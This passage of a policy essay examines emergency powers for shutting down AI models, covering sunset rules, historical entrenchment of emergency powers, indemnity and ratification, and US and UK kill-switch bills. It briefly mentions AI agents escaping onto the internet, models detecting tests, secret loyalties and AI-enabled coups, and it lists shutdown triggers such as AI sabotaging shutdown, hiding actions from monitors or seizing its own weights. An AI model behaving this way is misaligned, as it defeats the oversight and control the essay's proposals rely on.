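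The earlier lapse of the Defense Production Act, in 1990 and 1991, covered the whole of the Gulf War. The military managed by issuing priority orders under other statutes, but a law on AI shutdowns may have no such substitute. Congress could reduce the risk of a lapse by choosing an expiry date well away from its budget deadlines and requiring a vote at least three months before that date. It could also let orders already in force run to their own end dates after the law expires. That would protect a shutdown under way, although officials could not order a new one.

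### Time limits for an AI emergency

If the June 2026 order against Anthropic had depended on an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency would not have needed renewal until June 2027. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, so Congress would not have had to vote under the ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit either. The British rule and Ackerman's would both have required a vote after about a week.

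A week is a reasonable limit for a first order. When officials need an order in minutes, there is no time to vote first, so the limits have to apply afterwards. An automatic system or a duty officer could stop a model for 24 hours, after which the stop would end unless a senior official had confirmed it in writing. The confirmed order would last until the seventh day, by which time a judge would have ruled on it. A developer could keep its model off after an order ended, so an early lapse is most dangerous when the developer disagrees with the government about the risk.

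After that, Ackerman's two-month periods look too long. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, eight weeks passed between the agents' first escape onto the internet and the public announcement. Thirty-day periods would be better, and a narrow order could continue if each renewal won a larger majority than the last. Measures that need a two-thirds vote from the start, such as taking over a company, could keep that threshold, because raising it would let a very small minority end them.

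The enabling law needs a longer period before it expires, or legislators will renew it without reading it. Two years would give every new Congress one vote on it. But a technical definition of a dangerous model can go out of date much sooner, as the rapid rise in Chinese models' ability to detect when they are being tested suggests. The law could leave such definitions to an agency and make each one expire after six months unless the agency reissued it with a public explanation. The law would also need its own backup definition, so that officials could still invoke the powers if the agency was late.

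Officials could still get around all these limits by letting an order lapse and issuing the same one the next morning. The law should forbid a second order on the same facts unless the legislature approves it. Some dangers, such as a stolen model, will outlast any sensible series of renewals. After several months the legislature has had time to debate an ordinary law, so the main argument for using emergency powers no longer applies.

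## Why emergency powers outlast emergencies

Governments have often kept emergency powers for years after a legislature could have debated an ordinary law. A government can entrench these powers by renewing an emergency so often that it becomes permanent, by copying the powers into ordinary law, or by using them against the people who could have taken them away.

### Repeated renewal in the United States

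In November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. On November 3, 2026, President Trump extended it for a 48th year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) explains that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that work on the 1981 agreements continues.

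The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in force then, including a dozen that were at least 20 years old. The list shows no renewal for about six more, so their status is doubtful. Trump has since declared another emergency (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026), so about 50 are now in force.

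Most of these emergencies let the president block the property of particular foreigners, and renewing them burdens few American voters. Some have outlived their original purpose. Presidents kept renewing the 2001 export control emergency even after Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, partly to keep a few remaining provisions of the old law in force.

Renewal matters more when the powers apply at home. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, reports that agencies used the declaration to stop coal plants from retiring and to cut back environmental reviews, while the administration was trying to block wind farms. Trump renewed it a year later without further explanation. Diamond also counts emergency orders that do not rely on the main sanctions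 law, and finds that Trump issued roughly as many in one year as any other president since 2000 did in a whole presidency. The count is rough because it includes any order that contains the word "emergency".

### Absorption into ordinary law in France

On November 13, 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the Algerian war. This allowed police to search homes without a judge's warrant and the interior minister to confine people to their homes. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. Within weeks, the government also used house arrest to keep about two dozen environmental activists away from protests at the UN climate conference in Paris.

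Parliament extended the emergency six times. President Emmanuel Macron let it end on November 1, 2017, but only after parliament had written milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The minister can now confine a terrorism suspect to a town instead of a home, and police need a judge's approval before a search. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed the date and then made them permanent in 2021.

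The French got a public debate and better safeguards, which is more than most countries get from an entrenched emergency. But the emergency made the bill look moderate, because legislators compared it with warrantless searches instead of the law of early 2015, next to which it would have looked much harsher. Its supporters presented it as the way out of the emergency.

### Use against opponents in India

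In June 1975 an Indian court found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law and voided her seat in parliament. Thirteen days later the president, at her request, declared an emergency over "internal disturbance". India was still under an emergency from its 13-day war with Pakistan in 1971.

That night the authorities cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi and began arresting opposition leaders. Over the next 21 months they detained more than 100,000 people without trial. With many of its opposition members in jail, parliament amended the constitution so that courts could review neither the emergency nor Gandhi's election, and it put off the national vote due in 1976. The Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees could not challenge their detention while the emergency lasted.

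In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election. Historians still disagree about why, though she may have believed reports that she would win. Her party lost badly in March, she lost her own seat, and the emergency ended before she left office. In 1978 the new parliament tightened the rules on emergencies. A government can now declare one only over war, external aggression or armed rebellion. Both houses must approve it within a month by two-thirds of those voting, and again every six months. The government can no longer suspend the right to life and liberty during an emergency.

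India's recovery depended on a choice Gandhi did not have to make and on things she had left alone, including officials who counted the votes honestly and an army that stayed out of politics.

### Why officials keep the powers

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known general explanation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but never to its earlier size, a pattern he called a ratchet. The top federal income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918 and has never since fallen below 24 percent. Wartime agencies also became models for later ones. Congress created the War Finance Corporation in 1918 to lend to war industries, and in the Depression it set up a much larger lender along the same lines. Higgs thought the deepest change was in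 people's beliefs, because citizens who had lived under stronger government came to expect it.

Posner and Vermeule, who favor executive discretion in emergencies, reply that a ratchet needs a mechanism that lets powers grow but not shrink, and they think nobody has found a convincing one. They also note that Americans enjoy broader civil liberties than they did during the First World War, despite many emergencies since. Taxes and spending also rose greatly in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so some of the growth Higgs described would probably have happened anyway. These are strong objections to a general law that every crisis leaves the state permanently larger, but they leave open why particular powers last. Four causes come up repeatedly.

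The most concrete reason is that people's jobs or profits soon depend on an emergency power. Once an agency has hired staff and won a budget to use a power, its managers will tell legislators that the power is essential, and they may sincerely believe it. Likewise, the owners of a coal plant that stays open under the energy emergency have a reason to want another renewal. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and by corroding politics, more than through emergency powers themselves. If so, a law that made a declaration expire but left the new agency in place would leave much of the problem unsolved.

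Politicians also fear blame, because they may lose office for giving up a power too early but usually face no penalty for keeping it too long. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that France's emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency by six months. The emergency powers had not stopped the attack, but ending them had become politically impossible.

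The public gets used to emergency powers. Every president since Bush has extended the emergency Bush declared three days after September 11, so some voters have lived under it all their lives. McConnell writes in City Journal that its extraordinary powers "have become ordinary".

The last cause is a threat with no clear end. Bush's declaration cited a "continuing and immediate threat of further attacks". Although another attack would confirm that threat, no number of years without one could prove it had ended.

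### What the cross-national studies found

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75 percent, which shows that the estimate depends on how researchers set up the analysis. Both figures are relative. If 4 democracies in 100 would otherwise decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase means that 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

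Other studies look at constitutional rules. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) studies how governments in up to 122 countries responded to natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. Where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, more people died in disasters of similar severity. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

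Governments do not always follow strict rules, though. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115, about one in seven, to be unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Governments that needed the approval of a second legislative chamber were also more likely to act unconstitutionally, perhaps because demanding rules contain more requirements that a government in a hurry might violate. An AI emergency law that requires many approvals may carry the same risk.

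The COVID pandemic let researchers compare emergency measures in many countries at once. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates democracies, tracked 144 countries from March 2020 for violations such as emergency measures with no time limit, abusive policing, and limits on the legislature or the press. In its 2021 report, V-Dem counted major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, so most democracies avoided serious abuse in the first year. It found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer COVID deaths. This is evidence against the claim that a government has to choose between democratic standards and an effective response, although death counts from 2020 are unreliable in many countries.

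### Symptom or cause

None of these studies can easily show that emergencies cause democratic decline, because leaders who are already hostile to democracy may declare more of them. Imagine 100 democracies, 20 of which have such leaders. Ten of those 20 declare an emergency, and so do 8 of the other 80. Suppose democracy then declines in half of the hostile leaders' countries that declared an emergency, half of those that didn't, and none of the other 80. That is 5 of the 18 countries with an emergency (28 percent) and 5 of the 82 without one (6 percent). Decline is much more common in the countries with an emergency, even though the emergencies caused none of it.

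Hungary fits this pattern. In March 2020 its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew that authority in June but made a similar health emergency easier to declare. In 2022 the government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine and kept extending it for more than three years. But the Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid democratic decline from 2010, a decade before the pandemic, when Orbán returned to power with a large majority. Researchers can also wrongly attribute democratic decline to an emergency when both have a common cause. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and an economic crisis can weaken a democracy without any emergency.

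The research on natural disasters partly avoids this difficulty, since governments don't cause earthquakes. But they do choose how to respond, and countries with weak democracies may already have adopted constitutions that favor the executive. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which seems about right, because it may be a symptom of an unhealthy democracy and also make it worse. In India, Indira Gandhi wanted to stay in office before she had any emergency powers, but without them she could hardly have jailed the opposition and postponed the election.

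These studies therefore can't provide a value for q, the chance of entrenchment used in the decision rule for triggers. They suggest that q depends heavily on who holds office, and legislators writing a law for the next twenty years can't know who that will be.

### Emergencies that ended on time

Nearly 40 of the 91 American emergency declarations have ended or lapsed, although presidents replaced some with new ones on the same subject. The swine flu emergency of 2009 seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. It mainly relaxed rules for hospitals, and once the flu had passed, nobody had much to gain from keeping it.

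In September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush suspended a law on minimum pay for federal construction work in the affected area. Unions and members of his own party in Congress objected, and he restored the law after two months. The people who bore the cost of the suspension could see what they were losing, and they had allies whose support Bush needed.

Canada invoked its Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022, to clear truck convoys that were blocking central Ottawa in protest against pandemic rules. The government revoked the emergency nine days later, after the trucks had gone and while the Senate was still debating whether to confirm it. The act requires a public inquiry after every use. A federal judge later ruled that the government had lacked sufficient grounds to invoke the act.

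South Korea's emergency ended the fastest. Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and around 1 a.m. all 190 who were present voted to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift it when a majority of the assembly demands it. Yoon did so about six hours after his declaration, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. But the vote was possible only because many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or halfheartedly.

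In Canada and South Korea, a body the executive did not control could meet and vote, and everyone could see whether the supposed danger remained. In the American cases, the government either had little reason to keep the power or heard complaints from people it could not ignore. An AI emergency could lack most of these advantages. The danger may be invisible, an emergency order may apply only to one unpopular company, and the power may be very useful to the officials who hold it.

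### A danger that grows with each model

An AI crisis has a less clear end than a flood because AI models keep improving. Officials who have contained one dangerous model can always argue that the next will be worse, and they may be right. So they have an honest reason to keep their powers as well as a selfish one, and the honest reason is harder for a legislature to reject.

Improvements in AI models can also widen a power without any new decision. Suppose a law written in 2026 lets officials suspend any model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models the government forced Anthropic to withdraw that June. At first the law covers only a few models. If progress continues, ordinary commercial models will soon meet that threshold, and the power will extend to most of the industry. The Iran emergency, by contrast, never spread to new countries on its own. Orders that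 name a particular model avoid this problem, because each new model needs a new order with its own evidence.

A government that has seized a model would also have a strong reason to prolong the emergency. It could use the model to search intercepted messages or find weaknesses in an opponent's computers, and few outsiders would know. But the model would soon be out of date, and the government would then depend on the developer again unless the law also let it demand newer versions. A takeover law should therefore never extend automatically to a model's successors, and it should bar officials from using a seized model for anything except responding to the emergency.

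### Power that needs fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken one of the oldest protections against a seizure of power. Anyone attempting one has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might manage without them. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models.

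Emergency powers could contribute to each of these. A leader could order the armed forces to adopt AI systems quickly, without the usual testing, which would make a hidden loyalty easier to miss. An order that closed a model to the public but left it running for the government would create exclusive access. A mild version happened in late June 2026, when more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again but the public still had no access to Fable 5. This posed little danger of this kind because so many organizations shared the access, but the same arrangement with a single agency would be much more worrying.

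*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a slower version of the problem. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of that work, a government would lose some of its practical reasons to restore rights after an emergency, even if nobody had planned a coup.

One possible remedy is to train AI systems to refuse. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. This would work only as long as the training lasted, and whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it. The Pentagon's February 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude is therefore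 relevant here too. The model would also have to recognize illegitimate orders, and during an emergency an unlawful order may look much like a lawful one. A model that refused too readily could block a legitimate response.

All this work is prediction, since nobody has yet seized a country with AI. Armies still consist mostly of people, data centers need technicians and electricity, and legislators and journalists can use AI to watch the government. But the South Korean case shows how much can depend on a few hundred people hesitating for a few hours. An emergency law could preserve some of that hesitation by requiring a named person to approve each arrest, account closure or network shutdown, even where an AI system could carry it out alone.

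## Acting outside the law and seeking approval afterwards

Even a well-drafted emergency law will miss some dangers, and officials may one day have to choose between obeying the law and stopping an AI system. One old answer is that they may break the law if they do it openly. Afterwards they must tell the legislature what they did and why, concede that they may have had no authority, and ask for approval. Until they get it, they risk lawsuits or prosecution. A legislature or jury can refuse to excuse them, whereas Locke's theory of prerogative left people with no remedy short of resistance.

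### Ratification, indemnity, pardon and advance immunity

| | Who grants it | When | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Legislature | Afterwards | Supplies the missing authority, so the measure itself stands |
| Act of indemnity | Legislature | Afterwards | Shields people from lawsuits and prosecution over what they did |
| Pardon | Usually the head of state | Afterwards | Removes criminal punishment but leaves civil lawsuits alone |
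| Advance immunity | Legislature or courts | Before the act | Removes liability, so nobody has to ask for forgiveness |

The difference between a pardon and an indemnity matters most to the people who were harmed. In *Abeyesekere v. Jayatileke* (1930), a case from colonial Ceylon, one side argued that an indemnity, as legislation, can take away anyone's right to sue, which a pardon cannot do. A pardon is also easier to get, because the person who grants it may be an ally. In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. He had been vice president during the scheme.

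### Lincoln and Congress, 1861 to 1863

When Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter on April 12, 1861, Congress was not due to meet until December. Abraham Lincoln called a special session for July 4, and the Library of Congress's *Lincoln's Message to Congress* notes that he fought the war for three months without legislators' help. During that time he:

- called out 75,000 militia, which a 1795 law allowed;
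- blockaded Southern ports;
- enlarged the army and navy and called for 42,034 volunteers to serve for three years, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies;
- let the army suspend habeas corpus along the route between Philadelphia and Washington;
- had the Treasury advance $2 million to three private citizens to buy military supplies, although Congress had not appropriated the money.

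On May 25, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer suspected of helping to destroy railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring Merryman to court. The commander refused, and Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. Lincoln kept the suspension in force.

In his *Message to Congress in Special Session*, Lincoln justified these acts on different grounds. He thought the militia call and the blockade were legal. He had enlarged the forces "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify the decision, and he believed he had done nothing that Congress could not have authorized. He argued that the Constitution does not say who may suspend habeas corpus, and asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted to save that one. The message was unusually frank, but it left out the $2 million, which he explained to Congress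 only in May 1862.

Congress approved only some of Lincoln's actions. A resolution that would have endorsed the suspension of habeas corpus never came to a final vote. Senator John Sherman said he would have done what Lincoln did, but could not declare under oath that it was legal. On August 6, 1861, Congress ratified Lincoln's orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers in a section of a bill that raised soldiers' pay, but that section did not mention habeas corpus.

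In the *Prize Cases*, decided in March 1863, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the navy's seizure of the *Hiawatha* and other ships. The *Hiawatha*, a British ship, had finished loading in Virginia within the 15 days the navy allowed neutral vessels to leave, but it then waited two days for a tugboat, and the navy seized it on May 20, 1861. Justice Robert Grier reasoned mainly that a civil war existed in fact, so the president could blockade the enemy without waiting for Congress "to baptize it with a name". He added that if Lincoln had needed authority from Congress, the 1861 ratification had cured the defect. He conceded that approval after the fact might carry less weight in a criminal trial.

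Justice Samuel Nelson, writing for the four dissenters, thought that only Congress could turn a rebellion into a legal war, and noted that it could have assembled within 30 days. He considered the early seizures void and thought no later vote could validate them, because the owners had been trading lawfully when the navy took their ships. Grier's rule is more practical, since a country cannot easily undo a blockade two years later. But Nelson was right that when a legislature ratifies an official's act, someone who broke no law may lose property for good.

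In March 1863 Congress authorized the president to suspend habeas corpus and made his orders a defense against lawsuits and prosecutions over earlier arrests. The same law required officials to give federal judges lists of certain prisoners and to release those whom a grand jury did not indict. Merryman had sued the general who held him, but the case never reached trial. Indiana's supreme court refused to apply the new defense because it took away people's right to a remedy.

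Lincoln's case is the best example in support of acting first and seeking approval later. He summoned Congress himself and told it most of what he had done, and it approved only some of his actions. His position was still stronger than it looks, because most of the Southern members had left and by July Congress could hardly refuse to approve an army that was already in the field.

### Indemnity in Britain and its empire

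In Britain, Parliament almost routinely came to forgive officials who had broken the law in an emergency. Dicey's Victorian classic, *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, explains that suspending habeas corpus delayed prisoners' release or trial but did not make unlawful arrests legal, so prisoners could sue once the suspension ended. Officials counted on Parliament to pass an act of indemnity first, protecting them from these lawsuits. Parliament did so in 1801, after a suspension that had begun in 1794.

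Dicey thought officials who expected an indemnity were still restrained, because the relief was "prospective and uncertain" and its scope depended on the act's wording. The 1801 act covered arrests of suspected traitors, but he thought it would not have protected anyone who treated a prisoner with reckless cruelty. He reported, however, that Parliament had never disappointed officials who expected an indemnity after a long suspension of habeas corpus. If so, the narrow wording probably restrained them more than doubt about whether Parliament would pass an act.

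Dicey contrasted the 1801 act with one from Jamaica. In October 1865 protesters attacked the courthouse at Morant Bay and killed about 20 people. Governor Edward Eyre declared martial law, and his forces killed more than 400 people, flogged about 600 and burned roughly 1,000 homes. They also arrested George William Gordon, a critic of Eyre in the colony's assembly, in Kingston, where martial law did not apply. They took him to Morant Bay, where a military court tried him and he was hanged.

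According to Handford (2008), in *Edward John Eyre and the Conflict of Laws*, the assembly took up an indemnity bill on November 7 and passed it within three days, and Eyre himself signed it on November 10. Martial law ran until November 13, according to COVE's *Civil suit against Edward John Eyre nullified*, so Eyre had his indemnity before the emergency was over. The assembly was also a poor judge of what the public would forgive, since fewer than 1,800 people in a population of about 450,000 were registered to vote (Handford, 2008).

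Alexander Phillips, whom Eyre's forces had imprisoned, sued him in England. In 1869 the Court of Queen's Bench held in *Phillips v Eyre* that a governor could validly approve a law in his own favor. An appeals court also ruled for Eyre in 1870, and Phillips got nothing. Eyre faced some political accountability, losing his post after a royal commission criticized the punishments. Private campaigners tried repeatedly to have him prosecuted, but grand juries refused to indict him.

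The threat of lawsuits can also prolong an emergency. *Responsible government in the Dominions* explains that after a 1906 uprising in the colony of Natal, the government kept martial law in force until its indemnity act received royal assent, partly because civil courts could act once the fighting was over. The book also quotes the judges in London who refused in 1907 to consider the "policy or expediency or wisdom" of that act.

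Britain's Indemnity Act of 1920, passed after the First World War, was drafted more carefully. It protected only things officials had done in good faith, and according to the bill's long title in Hansard (1920), some people who lost the right to sue would get substitute remedies. The act also saved the government money, since it might otherwise have owed inflated wartime prices for what it had taken. Papers Past's *Indemnity Bill*, a newspaper report from that April, ran under the heading "To save countless millions". Hong Kong's *Indemnity Ordinance, 1922* (1922) followed the British model. It presumed good faith unless someone proved otherwise, but let people enforce final judgments they had already won.

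Parliament was less generous to the Burmah Oil Company. In 1942 British forces destroyed the company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In 1964 the judges of the House of Lords ruled three to two that the destruction had been lawful but that the government had to pay compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively abolished the right to such compensation and ended the company's case. No official needed forgiveness, since nobody had broken the law. The act protected the Treasury and left the company to bear the cost of a decision made for the whole country.

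### Immunity for telephone companies in 2008

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. Telephone companies helped, and customers filed about 40 lawsuits after the New York Times revealed the program in December 2005. Federal law already protected a company from lawsuits if it had a court order or a proper written certification from the attorney general, so the companies' need for a new law to protect them suggested that some might have had neither.

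In July 2008 Congress required judges to dismiss these lawsuits if the attorney general certified one of several facts. The most important was that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorized the program and that officials had found it lawful. The claims in the request did not have to be correct. A judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, though much of that evidence was secret. The law passed the House by 293 votes to 129 and the Senate by 69 to 28. A district judge dismissed most of the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

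The companies had a fair argument for immunity. They could not judge the intelligence themselves, and a firm that expects to be ruined for helping may refuse in the next emergency. But Qwest, a smaller telephone company, had refused to hand over customers' calling records without court approval, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. Immunity removed much of the advantage of being cautious. The law also ordered inspectors general to review the program, which gave the public some account of it. But the customers never got a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law.

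### Gross's extra-legal measures model

Oren Gross turned this practice into a theory. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, officials facing a grave danger may break the law if they believe they must, provided they admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to approve their actions, through a ratifying law, a jury's acquittal or re-election, or to let prosecutions and lawsuits proceed.

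Gross sees two advantages. Ordinary law stays intact, because nobody has to stretch a statute to cover what the official did. Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because they act before knowing whether anyone will forgive them. *Legality and Morality in International Law* (2019) discusses the model in connection with air strikes on Syria, where governments faced a similar choice between stretching the law and admitting that they had broken it. In the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models, officials stretched export control law to cover a chatbot and can now cite the episode as a precedent, which is the problem Gross wants to avoid.

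David Dyzenhaus objects that the model can't keep emergency action outside the law for long. If officials know they may break the law and get approval later, that procedure starts to work like a legal rule, but one without limits written in advance. Each act of indemnity also makes illegal conduct look lawful. Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, has more sympathy for admitting that emergency measures are outside the constitution, since pretending otherwise may make them normal. But he doubts the political check on these measures, because it depends on citizens and legislators being alert and willing to resist the executive, which no theory can guarantee.

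### Whether the risk of punishment restrains officials

Uncertainty about being forgiven restrains officials in the right cases only if forgiveness depends on whether they had good reason to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature forgives 90 percent of officials when the threat was real and 20 percent when it was not. An official who thinks there is an even chance that the threat is real has a 45 percent chance of not being forgiven. For an official who is 95 percent sure, the chance falls to about 14 percent, so better evidence makes it much safer to act. If a frightened legislature forgives 95 percent of officials in either case, the risk is 5 percent however weak the evidence is.

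Most historical cases resemble the second legislature. Jamaica's assembly forgave the killings within days, Parliament reliably protected officials after suspending habeas corpus, and Congress protected the telephone companies by large majorities in both houses. But Congress took almost two years to approve Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, and it took no action when Truman reported that he had seized the steel mills. In both cases Congress punished no one but did not give the president everything he wanted.

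Seeking approval afterwards works poorly when the legislature is partisan. If the president's party forgives everything he does and the other party forgives nothing, an official's fate depends on the next election rather than on the evidence. Secrecy is also a problem, since nobody can judge an act they don't know about. The NSA's warrantless surveillance program ran for four years before a newspaper exposed it, and Congress still gave legal immunity to the telecom companies that had helped.

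American presidents no longer face much personal legal risk for their official acts. Since 1982 the Supreme Court has barred private lawsuits for damages over these acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it ruled six to three that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using his core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. His motives do not count in deciding which acts were official. A president who ordered an illegal shutdown would therefore have little need to ask Congress for indemnity. He could still lose in court, face impeachment or be voted out, but those risks are smaller for a president in his final term with a loyal party in Congress.

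The ruling does not protect subordinates, but the president can pardon their federal crimes. They could still face state prosecution, and civil lawsuits where the law allows them. Gross's model now applies best to the people with the least power to decide. In an early American example, a navy captain named George Little seized a Danish ship in 1799 under orders that went further than the law allowed. The Supreme Court held him personally liable in 1804 even though he had followed orders, and Congress did not cover his losses until 1807.

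### Shutting down a data center without authority

Imagine that at 2 a.m. the head of a federal cybersecurity agency learns that an AI system is attacking hospitals from a data center in Virginia. No statute lets her order a shutdown, and finding a judge would take hours. She phones the operator and tells the night manager to switch everything off, and he does. The attack stops, but so does an ambulance dispatch service that ran in the same building, and a patient dies.

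If she followed Gross's model, she would tell Congress and the public the same morning that she had probably acted illegally. She would publish when and why she acted and what harm it caused, and keep the logs for investigators. She would not claim afterwards that an old communications law had authorized her action. Her own risk might still be modest, because when people sue a federal employee for negligence on the job, federal law usually makes the government the defendant instead, and the government has defenses of its own.

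The company could be worse off. Its contracts may excuse it for obeying a government order, but a phone call from an official with no authority might not count as one. The Defense Production Act's liability protection would not apply, because the call was not an order under that act. A careful lawyer would tell the night manager to ask for the order in writing, and the delay might kill more people than the shutdown would. If the company expects Congress to protect it from liability afterwards, as in 2008, it may instead obey any urgent caller who claims to be an official, including an impostor using a cloned voice.

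A legislature asked to forgive this shutdown should decide separately on ratification, protection from liability, and compensation, which past indemnity laws often combined. It could ratify the order for the hours it lasted, without authorizing another. It could protect the official and the company if both had acted in good faith and preserved their records, and the company had verified who was calling. A company that had exaggerated the danger to hurt a competitor would not be protected. The government should compensate the dead patient's family and the data center's other customers, whose claims the indemnity law would otherwise extinguish, as happened to Phillips and Burmah Oil. If the legislature did not vote within a week, the order would end and the ordinary law would apply to everyone involved.

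The same night would go better under a standing authority. The manager would know who may give the order and how to check it, the company would know it was protected, the operator could have moved the dispatch service to another building months earlier, and a judge would have a statute to apply. Asking for forgiveness offers none of this. Its main advantage is that it can cover a danger nobody imagined, which does not apply here because people have been discussing a shutdown for years.

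Under Jackson's categories, passing such a law would also weaken the legal position of a president who acted outside it. That is mostly a benefit, because it discourages officials from ignoring the statute when it is inconvenient. If the statute did not cover a danger, officials could still break the law openly and then ask for approval. The legislature should not promise that approval in advance, because officials who are sure of it have less reason to wait for better evidence.

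## Proposed emergency powers for AI compared

In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would give an official like the one in the Virginia example legal power to order the shutdown. Earlier proposals would mostly have limited or prepared models in advance. In early 2024, Gladstone AI, a company the US State Department had hired to study the risks, recommended that Congress cap the computing power used to train a model and create an agency to enforce the cap. Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

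### Three drafts side by side

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced as H.R. 9917 on July 23. OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier, but the bill's draft is dated July 13, so it was not a reaction to that news.

In Britain, a Labour member of Parliament proposed NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the computer networks behind essential services. Its text is in Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. The government proposed a different power in the same bill. It would let ministers order an essential service to stop using any supplier's product, including an AI developer's (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

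| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | NC12 (UK) | Supplier directions (UK government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system is helping to compromise an important network, with a catastrophic risk | The minister considers that a product creates, or could create, a risk to national security |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A secretary of state | A secretary of state |
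| Measures | Cut off users, or stop or shut down a model | Shut down an AI system or a whole data center | Make the service stop using, remove or modify the product |
| Duration | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Legislature | Gets a report, with no deadline | Gets a report within seven days, then a debate | Approves who may receive directions; gets yearly totals |
| Courts | D.C. Circuit, if the company asks within 60 days | High Court can cancel enforcement measures and order compensation | Ordinary judicial review |
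| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Criminal offense to break the rules on preparation | Fines |

None of these drafts sets an end date for an order. The official who issued it would also decide when to lift it, as the commerce secretary did in June 2026. The British government's clauses contain a 28-day limit, but it applies to the rules on who may receive a direction. In an urgent case, ministers could add new kinds of company to those rules immediately, but the addition would lapse unless both Houses approved it within 28 days, not counting long recesses. Anything ministers had already done under the rules would remain valid, and they could make the same rules again.

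### What H.R. 9917 covers

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It would cover such a system only if the company offers it to others, for example as an online service, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

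A revenue threshold makes less sense for an emergency power than for paperwork, where it spares small firms. A start-up that had spent $1 billion training a model but had not yet sold it would fall outside the law, however dangerous the model was.

The secretary could give an order after any of four kinds of covered incident:

1. The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
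2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

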